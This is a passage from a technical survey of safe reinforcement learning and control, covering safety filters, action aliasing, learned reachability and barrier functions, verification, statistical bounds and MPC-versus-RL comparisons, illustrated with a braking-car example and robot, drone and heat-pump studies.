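| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

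Adding the filter to the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty lowered its reward by about 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of these. The limits themselves may account for most of the rest, because the unfiltered policy had earned its 222 points while violating them. The filter used soft constraints, which allowed a few violations during training, but there were none in the final test with the filter on.

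However, training with an ordinary penalty for violations and no filter recovered about 10 of the 22 points. The remaining advantage of 2% is small compared with the variation between runs. On a real drone, filtered training raised the reward by 20% over the plain baseline but by only 1.5% over a baseline with a violation penalty. The clearer benefit of filtered training is that the system hardly ever violates its limits while learning.

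The policy trained with w = 1 also came to depend on the filter, and its reward fell from 214 to 31 without it. At w = 10 the average reward was the same with or without the filter, but every policy still violated the limits when flown without it. Engineers who train a policy this way should therefore keep the filter in the system permanently.

### Action aliasing

Filtering can also remove information that the learner needs. Suppose the car can accelerate as well as brake, and a control barrier function (CBF) with α = 1 limits its actions. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², so it changes proposed accelerations of 0 and +3 m/s² to −2.5 m/s². Both proposals then lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that +3 m/s² was much further from the safe range.

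*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. It matters for *actor-critic* methods, in which a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor, the policy, moves towards higher values. An accurate critic gives every proposal from −2.5 upwards the same value. If the task calls for a gentle stop, the car should start by braking fully, but a policy that proposes coasting gets no higher value for proposing slightly more braking, so it may never learn to brake harder than −2.5.

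Random exploration can help the learner discover that braking harder than 2.5 m/s² is better. If its proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², about 0.6% of them brake that hard. If the mean is +3 m/s², only about one in 50 million does.

Aliasing does no harm if the best safe action is the one the filter substitutes. For example, if the car's only aim is to reach the wall quickly, −2.5 is the best action the filter allows at 50 metres, and it makes no difference whether the policy proposes 0 or +3.

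### In the environment or in the policy

Training can treat a projection filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, and aliasing affects the two approaches differently. In the first, which Oh and colleagues use, the critic evaluates proposed actions and the learning algorithm stays unchanged. In the second, the critic evaluates executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the filter's output.

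When the filter is part of the policy, the critic can assign a higher value to braking harder than 2.5 m/s². But the filter still outputs −2.5 when the proposal changes from 0 to −0.1, so the calculated effect of the change is zero. For this one-dimensional action, the correction matrix M of Gros and colleagues is also zero. The gradient estimate is unbiased, but it gives no direction for improving the policy.

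Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the safety filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. They also show that the two arrangements produce identical updates for stochastic policies whose critic evaluates only states. With deterministic policies, learning differs because a filter in the policy always blocks some directions of improvement at the boundary, while a filter in the environment does so only if the critic is accurate. An imperfect critic may have a slight slope where an accurate one would be flat, and that slope leads the policy out of the flat region.

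They tested this on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs for each setting. With the deterministic algorithm TD3, filtering in the environment and filtering in the policy performed similarly on the pendulum, but filtering in the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With A2C, which uses a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates states, the results were identical, as the proof implies.

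The most common remedy is to penalise corrections, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. With w = 1, coasting at 50 metres incurs a penalty of 2.5² = 6.25 and accelerating at 3 m/s² incurs 5.5² = 30.25, so the learner can now distinguish them. Under a perfect filter, this penalty need not change the best outcome, because the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and never incur it. A crash penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning has no such guarantee. The weight still affects training, because an exploring policy is penalised whenever it randomly proposes an unsafe action. This may be why the drone's reward fell when w rose from 1 to 100.

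For a filter in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues compared two remedies. One adds the size of the current correction to the policy's training loss, which moves unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe actions but no further. The other, which is new, trains a second critic to predict future corrections, so it can also guide the policy further inside that boundary. The second critic worked better for balancing and energy management, while the simpler loss worked better in the obstacle tasks, where the best actions usually lay on the boundary.

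With the better remedy for each task, TD3 with the filter in the policy did at least as well as TD3 with a penalised filter in the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Filtering in the environment is therefore the sensible default, particularly since it needs no change to the algorithm. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* avoids a penalty weight by alternating steps that improve task performance with steps that train the policy to reproduce the corrected actions.

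The separation theorem holds despite aliasing because it concerns the best policy that learning can reach, while aliasing affects whether and how fast a particular algorithm reaches it. A method that stores a separate value for each of a few actions can treat aliased actions as harmless ties. A neural network trained by following a gradient can get stuck in the flat region that aliasing creates, and the theorem guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. Oh and colleagues' experiments used stochastic policies, which explore beyond the flat region more easily than deterministic ones.

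### The price of an over-cautious filter

The theorem also requires a filter that allows every safe action. For a more cautious filter, the same proof shows only that learning can find the best policy among those the filter allows. Suppose there is a side turning 45 metres before the wall, and the car should reach it as fast as possible. The car approaches from far away at 20 m/s and can't speed up. If the filters can act at any instant, they have these effects:

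| Filter | Distance from the wall where braking must start | Highest speed at the turning |
|---|---|---|
| Least-restrictive | 40 m, after the turning | 20 m/s |
| CBF, α = 4 | 45 m | 20 m/s |
| CBF, α = 1 | 60 m | about 19 m/s |
| CBF, α = 0.5 | 80 m | about 17 m/s |

Training cannot recover the 3 m/s lost with α = 0.5. On another task, the same caution may reduce performance by almost nothing. For instance, the gentlest stop from 60 metres satisfies the condition for α = 1 until the car is within two metres of the wall. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that an overly cautious filter hurts performance most where rewards are high. Its method therefore gives more weight to situations from high-reward runs when training the filter.

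A more cautious filter can perform better if the policy hasn't trained with it. The policy that always coasts from 60 metres has a braking cost of 100 with the least-restrictive filter but only about 80 with the CBF at α = 1, because the CBF spreads the braking out. Oh and colleagues' advice to use the most permissive filter available therefore applies to policies that train with the filter. An engineer who adds a filter to a finished policy may prefer one that intervenes earlier.

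### Actions that are safe by construction

A designer can avoid corrections by giving the learner only safe options. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated quadcopter in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*. Each action selects a feedback controller from a fixed list, and the controllers differ in how strongly they react to errors in position, speed and other variables. They call an action admissible if it keeps the system in a chosen safe set from every state in that set. Any policy that picks from a list of admissible actions is safe, and there is no aliasing because the system always executes the learner's choice.

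For the car, the list could be braking at 3, 4 or 5 m/s². In the set of states from which braking at 3 m/s² is enough to stop before the wall, all three options keep the car in the set, so it can switch between them in any order. Coasting can't be on the list because it is unsafe at the set's boundary, so the car must brake even when the wall is far away. From 200 metres at 20 m/s, the gentlest option stops it 133 metres short of the wall. A filter avoids this restriction because the actions it allows depend on the state.

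In the quadcopter tests, the trained policy had an average reward of −1,873, compared with −2,353 for random choices from the same list. It switched controllers 27 times per run, compared with 987 for the random policy. None of the four policies tested, including the random one, violated a limit in its 40 runs. The tests did not include a policy free to choose thrust and torque directly, so they don't show how much the restricted list reduces performance.

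The safety proof also has a gap. Tsai and colleagues show that each controller, used on its own, keeps the system inside a set whose shape depends on the controller. Switching can take the system out of one controller's set while it is still inside another's, and repeated switching could take it further. The random policy's 40 runs without a violation are reassuring, but they are also consistent with a true failure rate of about 7% per run. Proving that all the controllers preserve the same set would close the gap, as it does for the three braking levels.

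## Where does the safe set come from when the system is large or unknown?

Engineers can check the three braking levels by hand because the car's safe set has a formula. For most machines, a computer has to find the set numerically. In the standard method, the computer lays a grid over the state space, starts with the safety margin at each point, and applies the Bellman equation for the safety value function until the values stop changing. This works for any dynamics an engineer can write down, but every additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points.

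For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) evaluated a vehicle with three state variables on a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 points, or about 170 per variable. The table shows how many points larger systems need at that resolution and at a much coarser one.

| State variables | 170 points per variable | 20 points per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29,000 | 400 |
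| 3 | 4.9 million | 8,000 |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 64 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10²² | 10¹³ |
| 36 | 2 × 10⁸⁰ | 7 × 10⁴⁶ |

At four bytes per value, the fine grid needs 20 megabytes for three variables and 97 terabytes for six. The coarse grid needs 256 megabytes for six, but if one variable is a distance from 0 to 100 metres, the grid points along it are more than five metres apart. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about five continuous variables. Tonkens and Herbert put it at about six, but even a simple model of a quadrotor has ten.

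Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid by searching for a polynomial barrier function, but these programs also grow rapidly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *λ-Reachability*).

### A safety equation that a learner can use

Reinforcement learning handles large state spaces by training a neural network on the states the system visits. The safety equation is poorly suited to this because it can pass on errors in full, whereas the discount in an ordinary Bellman equation shrinks them in every round. Suppose the car is standing still 10 metres from the wall, so its next state is the same as its present one. The equation becomes V = min{10, V}, which holds for every V up to 10. A network that starts with a value of −5 satisfies the equation exactly, so training never corrects the value, even though the car is safe.

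Applying the equation need not bring two different guesses closer together, so it isn't a *contraction*. A grid calculation still converges because it starts from the safety margin, and from there the values can only fall towards the right answer. A neural network can't reliably do the same, since training it on one state also changes its values for others.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount. Their *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

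V(x) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where ℓ is the safety margin. It treats each step as if the run might end there with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margin would count. For the stationary car with γ = 0.9, the guess of −5 rises to −3.5, −2.15, −0.94 and then 0.16, and eventually approaches 10. Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest difference between two guesses, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

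Ordinary Q-learning can now estimate the safe set without a model. After taking action u in state x and arriving in x′, the learner moves Q(x, u) towards

(1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

Fisac and colleagues used this approach to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

However, the discount gives extra weight to the present margin, which makes the values too optimistic. The table shows the effect for a car at 20 m/s that makes one decision per second and needs 40 metres to stop.

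| γ | Shortest distance judged safe | Largest possible share of the initial error left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33.0 m | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 39.3 m | 37% |
| 0.999 | 39.9 m | 90% |
| 1 | 40 m | 100% |

With γ = 0.9, even a perfect solution classifies cars as safe when they are seven metres too close. Engineers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the property that made learning stable.

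Other versions avoid the optimism. Hsu and Rubies-Royo's group proved that if the system must also reach a target, a similar discounted equation is conservative for every γ. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) discounts the future margins themselves, which leaves their signs unchanged, so the exact solution gives the right set.

### Learning when a humanoid will fall

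Learning with the discounted equation is also slow, because each update passes information back by only one step. If a robot falls 50 steps from now, that information takes about 50 updates to reach the present state. Chen and colleagues instead use the worst margin observed over a random number of future steps, about 100 on average. They include the network's estimate for the rest of the run only with a certain probability, which is enough to make the equation a contraction.

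The method was tested on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The network had to predict whether the robot, under its existing walking policy, would lose its balance or be hit by a thrown ball. The table shows how often the network classified a state as safe when a failure was coming. The last column is for a network trained directly on the outcomes of simulated runs.

| Task | One-step discounted equation | Multi-step method | Trained on outcomes |
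|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, simulation | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Balance, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, simulation | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The multi-step method is clearly better than the one-step equation. But on the real robot, even the network trained on outcomes missed a fifth of the dangerous states in the balance task, so most of the remaining error there probably comes from differences between the simulation and the robot. The theorem guarantees that the exact updates converge, but not that a trained network classifies any particular state correctly. The values apply to only one walking policy, and a better policy might recover from some of the states this one can't.

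### Training against an opponent

To allow for disturbances, researchers can train two policies against each other, one for the controller and one for an opponent that picks the disturbances. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives the opponent the controller's action before it responds, and trains the opponent faster than the controller so that it stays close to its best response.

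The result is a function Q(x, u, d), the worst margin from state x onwards after action u and disturbance d. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β sets how much of the present safety value has to remain after one step. For example, β(V) = 0.9V lets the system give up at most a tenth of it. The condition works like a control barrier function but doesn't require equations of motion, so engineers can use it with a simulator whose internal workings they don't know.

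Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. The opponent could push the robot's body anywhere with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if a corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter, 38% with a learned least-restrictive filter and 100% with the new filter. They explain that a filter that waits until the last moment to intervene leaves no room for errors in the network. This limits the case for the most permissive filter, because that case assumes the safe set is correct.

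Fifty runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 6%. All 50 were also against the same trained opponent. The proof of safety under every bounded disturbance applies to the exact value function. For the trained network, Oh and colleagues prove only that the filter's condition also holds against opponents similar to the trained one, if the trained opponent is locally the worst case.

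### Neural barrier functions

A *neural barrier function* replaces a hand-written barrier function h with a network. Training penalises the network at sampled states where h has the wrong sign or where no available action meets the barrier condition. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) instead train the network to satisfy the equation for the control barrier-value function, which requires a model of the dynamics.

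Kim and Sharpless's group tested the new method on three simulated vehicles that had to avoid one another, with nine state variables in total. When the networks were used as filters, an established neural barrier method wrongly classified the starting state as safe in 28–31% of test runs, compared with 0.8–2.2% for the new method. The group then simulated runs from 3 million starting states, measured how far the network overestimated safety and subtracted a correction from its values. The correction eliminated these errors in the tests, but it raised the share of runs in which the network classified a safe state as unsafe from zero to 7–16%.

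*VertexCBF* (2026) extends learned barriers to systems with up to 13 state variables and 6 controls. It gives no formal bound on the network's error and relies on many test runs.

### Models with error bars

If the dynamics are unknown, engineers can also learn a model and compute the safe set for the worst case within its estimated error. A common choice is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar, wider where there are fewer data. Suppose test stops put the car's braking at 5 m/s², give or take 0.5. If more tests reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, the distance the safe set requires at 20 m/s falls from 44.4 metres to 40.8.

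These error bars depend on assumptions. A Gaussian process fitted to smooth data from two dry stretches of road may give a narrow error bar for a patch of ice between them. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) notes that probabilistic guarantees for boundaries estimated this way assume that the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) instead measures the fitted model's errors on recorded trajectories.

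### A proof about the model or evidence about the machine

Control theorists regard a learned certificate as a guess until someone verifies it. With a learned safe set, an action is admissible if the network classifies the resulting state as safe, but the action may still be unsafe. Training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states, while the safety guarantee requires the condition to hold throughout the set.

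Learning researchers reply that engineers can usually verify only small systems with known equations, and that a set verified for the wrong model protects very little, as when a car uses the dry-road set on a wet road. Oh et al. add that most barrier functions designed for disturbances certify only part of the maximal safe set.

Both objections are sound, but they concern different errors. The three-vehicle test simulated known dynamics, so the older method's wrong acceptances came from the network, and verification could have exposed them. In the humanoid's balance task, the network was almost perfect in simulation, so verifying it against the simulator would have caught few of the failures it missed on the real robot.

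### Verifying a trained network

The most rigorous check is to prove that a trained network meets the barrier condition everywhere. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the dynamics in each. A region passes if the worst combination of these bounds meets the condition. If even the best combination fails, the barrier function is invalid. When the bounds establish neither result, the program splits the region and tries again.

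The faulty barrier h = d − v²/20, which assumes brakes twice as strong as the car's, shows how this works. With α = 1 and full braking, the condition is h ≥ v/2. For speeds between 19 and 21 m/s, v/2 is between 9.5 and 10.5, and the regions give:

| Distance | Range of h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 42 m | 17.95 to 23.95 | Passes |
| 29 to 31 m | 6.95 to 12.95 | Split and repeat |
| 23 to 25 m | 0.95 to 6.95 | Fails, so the barrier is invalid |

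Vertovec and colleagues fully verified six networks. The fastest verification took 1.7 seconds and used 1,432 regions, while verifying a network with the same layer sizes for a different system took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions. On the two networks that an older solver could also verify, the new method was more than 300 times faster. Full verification covers every state in the model, including those that random tests would miss. But the method needs bounds on the dynamics, and the size of the network and the number of state variables still limit what it can verify.

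### Simulating the learned policy

Checking only the states that the system is about to enter takes less computation. Hsu and Rubies-Royo's group treats the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and uses it as the fallback in a Simplex-style filter, which simulates each action before allowing it. For a simple car that had to reach a target, the network alone had false-success rates of 6.6% and 7.9% at two turning rates. Simulation reduces these rates to zero by construction, provided the simulator is accurate.

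Yun and colleagues use such simulations to build a guarantee that holds for unlimited time. They first certify a small set around a steady state, in which a simple controller can keep the system forever. A learned fallback policy then tries to reach this set within a fixed time without violating a constraint. Every state from which it succeeds belongs to a larger controlled-invariant set. For example, if the certified set contains the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall, and the learned policy brakes at only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must be at least 50 metres from the wall to be in the larger set, ten metres more than necessary.

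They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a three-metre ceiling, so even a perfect controller had to leave the loop. The quadrotor flew 10,000 test runs with each method.

| Method | Safe runs | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
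| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Shield with a recovery policy | 100% | 1.99 m |
| New filter, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New filter, learned fallback | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned fallback reduced the error because it could recover from more states near the ceiling. In a separate test on the three-variable vehicle with a longer simulation time, the learned set covered 98% of the maximal safe set on the cross-section examined.

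Training the quadrotor's fallback policy took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and its task policy took almost 13 hours. Each decision then took 0.62 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate the fallback and calculate its sensitivity to the starting state grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies this computation by at most about eight, whereas it squares the number of points in a grid. This is the strongest of these results for a system too large for a grid, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how well the network learned. But the proof assumes known dynamics without disturbances, and all the tests were in simulation.

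### Statistical bounds

If neither a full proof nor a simulation before each action is practical, engineers can estimate how often the learned set is wrong. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a standard formula for the number of random samples:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + k)

Here ε is the acceptable probability of an error, β is the chance of drawing misleading samples, and k is the number of quantities fitted to the samples. With ε = 1%, β = 0.1% and k = 1, the formula requires 1,582 samples. It doesn't include the number of state variables, so this approach remains practical for large systems.

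For a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, Smith and colleagues first certify a conservative safe set. During the race, their method samples states near the set's boundary to recover some that the first check rejected. The drone overtook its opponent safely more often than with the baseline methods, but this sampling uses computing time during flight.

A statistical bound limits the share of *sampled* states that the learned set misclassifies, which can differ greatly from the failure rate in use. Suppose the set wrongly accepts a car moving at 20 m/s when it is 39 to 40 metres from the wall. If the samples are spread evenly between 39 and 139 metres, only 1% of them fall in this strip. But a policy that coasts until a least-restrictive filter intervenes enters the strip on every approach and crashes every time. Engineers should therefore sample states that the filtered system will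 visit, with extra samples near the boundary.

More samples don't easily solve this. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many random runs it takes to map all the states a system can reach to within a distance r. They proved that for n state variables, the number has to grow roughly in proportion to

(e^(LT) / r)ⁿ

where T is the length of the runs and L measures how fast nearby paths can separate. Halving r takes four times as many samples with two variables and 4,096 times as many with twelve. The exponential growth that makes grids impractical therefore returns when random samples have to locate a boundary accurately everywhere. The proof doesn't cover methods that choose each sample in the light of earlier ones. In tests on a simulated robot arm, such a method needed fewer samples, but the number still grew with dimension in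 much the same way.

A statistical bound can come from trials on the real machine, so unlike a proof about a model, it can account for errors that no simulator reproduces. But it can require many trials, and each failure may damage the robot. By the same formula, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of trials from 1,582 to 15,816.

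## Solving for each action or learning the policy beforehand

The controller has to choose each action before the next one is due, no matter how engineers obtain the safe set. A computer can solve for each action when the system needs it, as in MPC, or do most of the computation beforehand and store the result in a grid or a neural network. Kungurtsev and colleagues describe MPC and reinforcement learning as two simplifications of the same dynamic programming problem. MPC looks ahead from the present state, while reinforcement learning builds the dynamics and the constraints into a learned value function.

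The timing matters because the system keeps moving while the computer works. At 20 m/s, the car travels less than a millimetre in the 0.02 milliseconds that a small network needs, 84 centimetres in 42 milliseconds and 80 metres in four seconds. If it coasts for a computing time τ before the brakes respond, it can stop only if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + vτ

With a four-second solver, the car needs 120 metres instead of 40.

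### How long an action takes

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) timed both kinds of controller on a simulated heat pump in a Brussels house. Their MPC took about four seconds per action because it planned 24 hours ahead each time, choosing whether to run the pump at each of 96 steps. A trained network took 22 microseconds on the same processor. Both were fast enough, since the controller acts only once every 15 minutes.

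A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped nuclear fusion machine, allows much less time: the control cycle in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) was 20 milliseconds. In simulation, the best MPC planned five steps ahead and controlled the plasma's rotation about as well as a learned policy, but it took 42 milliseconds per action, while the policy took 0.29. The MPC versions fast enough for this cycle planned only two steps ahead, and the best of them scored 18% worse than the five-step version. The comparison measured tracking but did not measure constraint violations.

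The quadratic program of a control barrier function (CBF) is much smaller than most MPC problems. As a rough indication of speed, the controller in *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) evaluates a network and solves a quadratic program in a total of 0.116 milliseconds. Looking up a value in a stored value function should be at least as fast as evaluating a network if the grid fits in memory. With six state variables, interpolating between grid points combines 64 stored values, while Liebeskind and colleagues' network performs about 73,000 multiplications.

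| Method | Typical time per action | What can fail | Adding a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds | No plan exists, or the solver is late | Add it to the problem and recheck the terminal set |
| CBF quadratic program | About 0.1 milliseconds | No action meets every condition | Add a condition with a valid barrier function |
| Value-function look-up | Probably microseconds | The grid is too coarse or out of date | Recompute the grid |
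| Trained network | 0.02 to 0.3 milliseconds | The action is wrong, with no warning | Usually retrain |

In their survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers can usually put a tight bound on a network's computing time. Nonlinear MPC often has no such bound, and the solver may fail to find a feasible solution. Convex quadratic programs are an exception, which is one reason engineers like them for safety filters.

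More frequent decisions aren't always better, even when a network is fast enough to make them. Reiter and colleagues note that if the time step is very short, each action affects the outcome so little that errors in the learned values can exceed the differences in value between actions.

### Changing the rules after training

The usual argument for solving online is that an engineer can add a constraint without retraining anything, but MPC also relies on work done beforehand, which may need redoing. Suppose the car becomes a bus with standing passengers, so it may brake at no more than 3 m/s². Changing the limit in the planning problem takes one line. But the old terminal set was computed for braking at 5 m/s², and the bus now needs about 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. From 80 metres away, a controller with one-second plans would coast to 60 metres, which is within the old set, and the bus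 could then no longer stop in time.

A terminal set that contains only states in which the bus is stationary remains valid under the new limit. The plan must then cover the whole stop, which takes seven one-second steps from 20 m/s. This makes the online calculation longer, but the controller is easier to change.

Clamping a trained network's output to 3 m/s² would also satisfy the new limit, but a policy that had learned to start braking at 50 metres would hit the wall. Designers can prepare a network for changes they foresee. Liebeskind and colleagues varied the comfort limits during training and gave the network the current and future limits as inputs, so the same network could follow different temperature ranges. A new kind of limit, such as a cap on noise at night, would still require retraining.

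In *Respect the Unstable, Scale and Constraints in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Theodorou (2025) argues that expensive training makes little economic sense for large networks that operators have to re-optimise often, such as satellite constellations, data centres and air traffic. These problems also lack human experts whose decisions a neural network could copy. The argument is strongest where the constraints themselves keep changing. If only the numbers in them change, as with the comfort limits, a designer can train one neural network on many versions of the problem.

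### The drone race

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compared learning with optimal control for flying a drone through seven gates as fast as possible, a task where small errors cause crashes. One optimal-control method, trajectory tracking, took hours to compute the fastest path in advance and then used MPC to follow it on schedule. The other, contouring control, used MPC to advance along a path as fast as possible without straying far from it.

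The learned policy had no path to follow. At each step, its reward was

r = ‖g − p_old‖ − ‖g − p_new‖ − 0.01 · ‖ω‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p_old and p_new are the drone's positions before and after the step, and ω is its rate of rotation. The policy therefore earned reward for getting closer to the gate. A collision had a penalty of 10, and finishing the race earned 10.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone, but the learner trained on randomly varied versions of it. In simulation, each method flew the drone from 50 starting positions. The table shows average lap times and the share of successful runs.

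| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On a more powerful drone, the policy completed all 15 test laps. In a separate contest, it beat three professional pilots, two of them international champions. However, it had near-perfect position measurements from a motion-capture system and reacted with less delay than the pilots.

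Song and colleagues then tested why RL had outperformed the MPC. They trained a policy to follow the same fastest path as the MPC, and it did so less accurately, so RL was not the better optimiser. Next they used RL to train a separate policy for each objective, this time without varying the model. The policy rewarded for progress passed every gate in the realistic simulation, while the one rewarded for following the path failed. They concluded that RL had done better because it optimised a better objective. The fastest path uses all the available thrust, so a drone that drifts off it has little power left for corrections, whereas a policy that only has to reach the gates can choose another route.

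This explanation is convincing for the methods Song and colleagues compared, but the experiment doesn't show that online planning has to use the worse objective. They say classical optimal control can't optimise progress through the gates because that reward is not convex. The sampling-based MPC that Reiter and colleagues describe needs only a simulator and could use the same reward, though it becomes slow for long plans. The optimal-control methods also had no explicit allowance for model errors. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with reduced thrust had succeeded on every real flight, at 6.12 seconds a lap. Much of the learned policy's advantage came from needing a smaller safety margin.

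*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a later study of drone control, gives reason for caution about such comparisons. It found that earlier comparisons had favoured RL by giving it better access to the task's objective, to data for tuning and to the future path. The study compared RL with geometric controllers, which use explicit formulas, rather than with MPC, but one of these three advantages is the difference in objectives that Song and colleagues identified.

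### Comparisons that count violations

In the applied studies that Reiter and colleagues reviewed, MPC usually outperformed RL when its model was accurate, by less than 4% in two cases and 16% in another. Some studies found RL better when the model was poor, but they had not tried robust MPC. Good performance is weak evidence that a controller meets its constraints, because it can sometimes score better by ignoring them.

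Liebeskind and colleagues measured both. Their heat pump had to use little energy while keeping the house within a temperature range. They measured violations in kelvin-hours, so one degree outside the range for two hours counts as 2. In the soft version, the controller received a weighted penalty for violations. In the hard version, MPC used a much larger penalty, and the learners adjusted a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a violation budget of zero. The table gives averages over three two-week tests.

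| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft limit | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Soft actor-critic, soft limit | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |

With the hard limit, MPC used 18% less energy than the learner and had 42% less violation. It also had better information, including exact forecasts for the full 24 hours and of the heat the occupants would give off. The learner received weather forecasts for only five points in time, up to 12 hours ahead.

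A budget of zero was also impossible to meet, because a run could start outside the range and the house had no cooling. The zero-duality-gap theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly below the budget. Without such a policy, the multiplier rose to its cap of 100 in every run. The learner's energy use therefore depended partly on an arbitrary cap.

With soft limits, the two approaches offered similar trade-offs between energy and comfort. MPC did better in the two cold periods and soft actor-critic in the mildest period. For this building, how the designer expressed the limit affected energy use more than whether the controller planned or learned.

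### Planning with a learned value function

Model predictive control (MPC) can use a learned value function as its terminal cost, so that a short plan accounts for costs beyond its horizon. One method does this for linear systems, planning just one step ahead. Its value function is a convex, piecewise quadratic neural network, which keeps the online problem easy to solve.

Bertsekas treats MPC and RL as versions of this scheme. Training beforehand produces an approximate value function, and planning during operation improves on the policy that the function alone would give. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead from the current position and uses a network trained beforehand to judge the positions it reaches. Bertsekas shows that the planning step is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations, applied to Bellman's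 equation.

For example, suppose a number x changes by u at each step, each step costs x² + u², and there are no limits. The best achievable total cost is about 1.618x². A learner's estimate of x² would be 38% too low, but a controller that uses it to plan one step ahead sets u = −0.5x, and its total cost is 1.667x², only 3% above the best. Halving the error in the estimate reduces the extra cost to about 0.5%. But if the learner estimates the future cost as zero, the controller never acts and the total cost is infinite.

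This helps with performance more than with safety. A small error in a value function may reduce performance by 3%, but one in a safe set can let the car pass the last point where it could have stopped, so the terminal set still needs its own check.

### Tuning, imitating and dividing the work

Sébastien Gros and Mario Zanon proposed using an MPC controller as the policy and letting RL adjust its parameters, such as those in the model, the cost function and the safety margins. The heat-pump controller in Trondheim is an example. This kind of controller still solves a planning problem for every action, so tuning its parameters doesn't save computing time.

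Every plan still meets the limits according to the tuned model, but the real car may not. Suppose the learner raises the assumed braking deceleration from 5 to 6 m/s² because late braking scored well in training. The terminal set would then allow the car to travel at 20 m/s when it is 33 metres from the wall, seven metres less than it needs to stop. Designers should therefore fix the parameters that safety depends on, or restrict them to values that measurements support.

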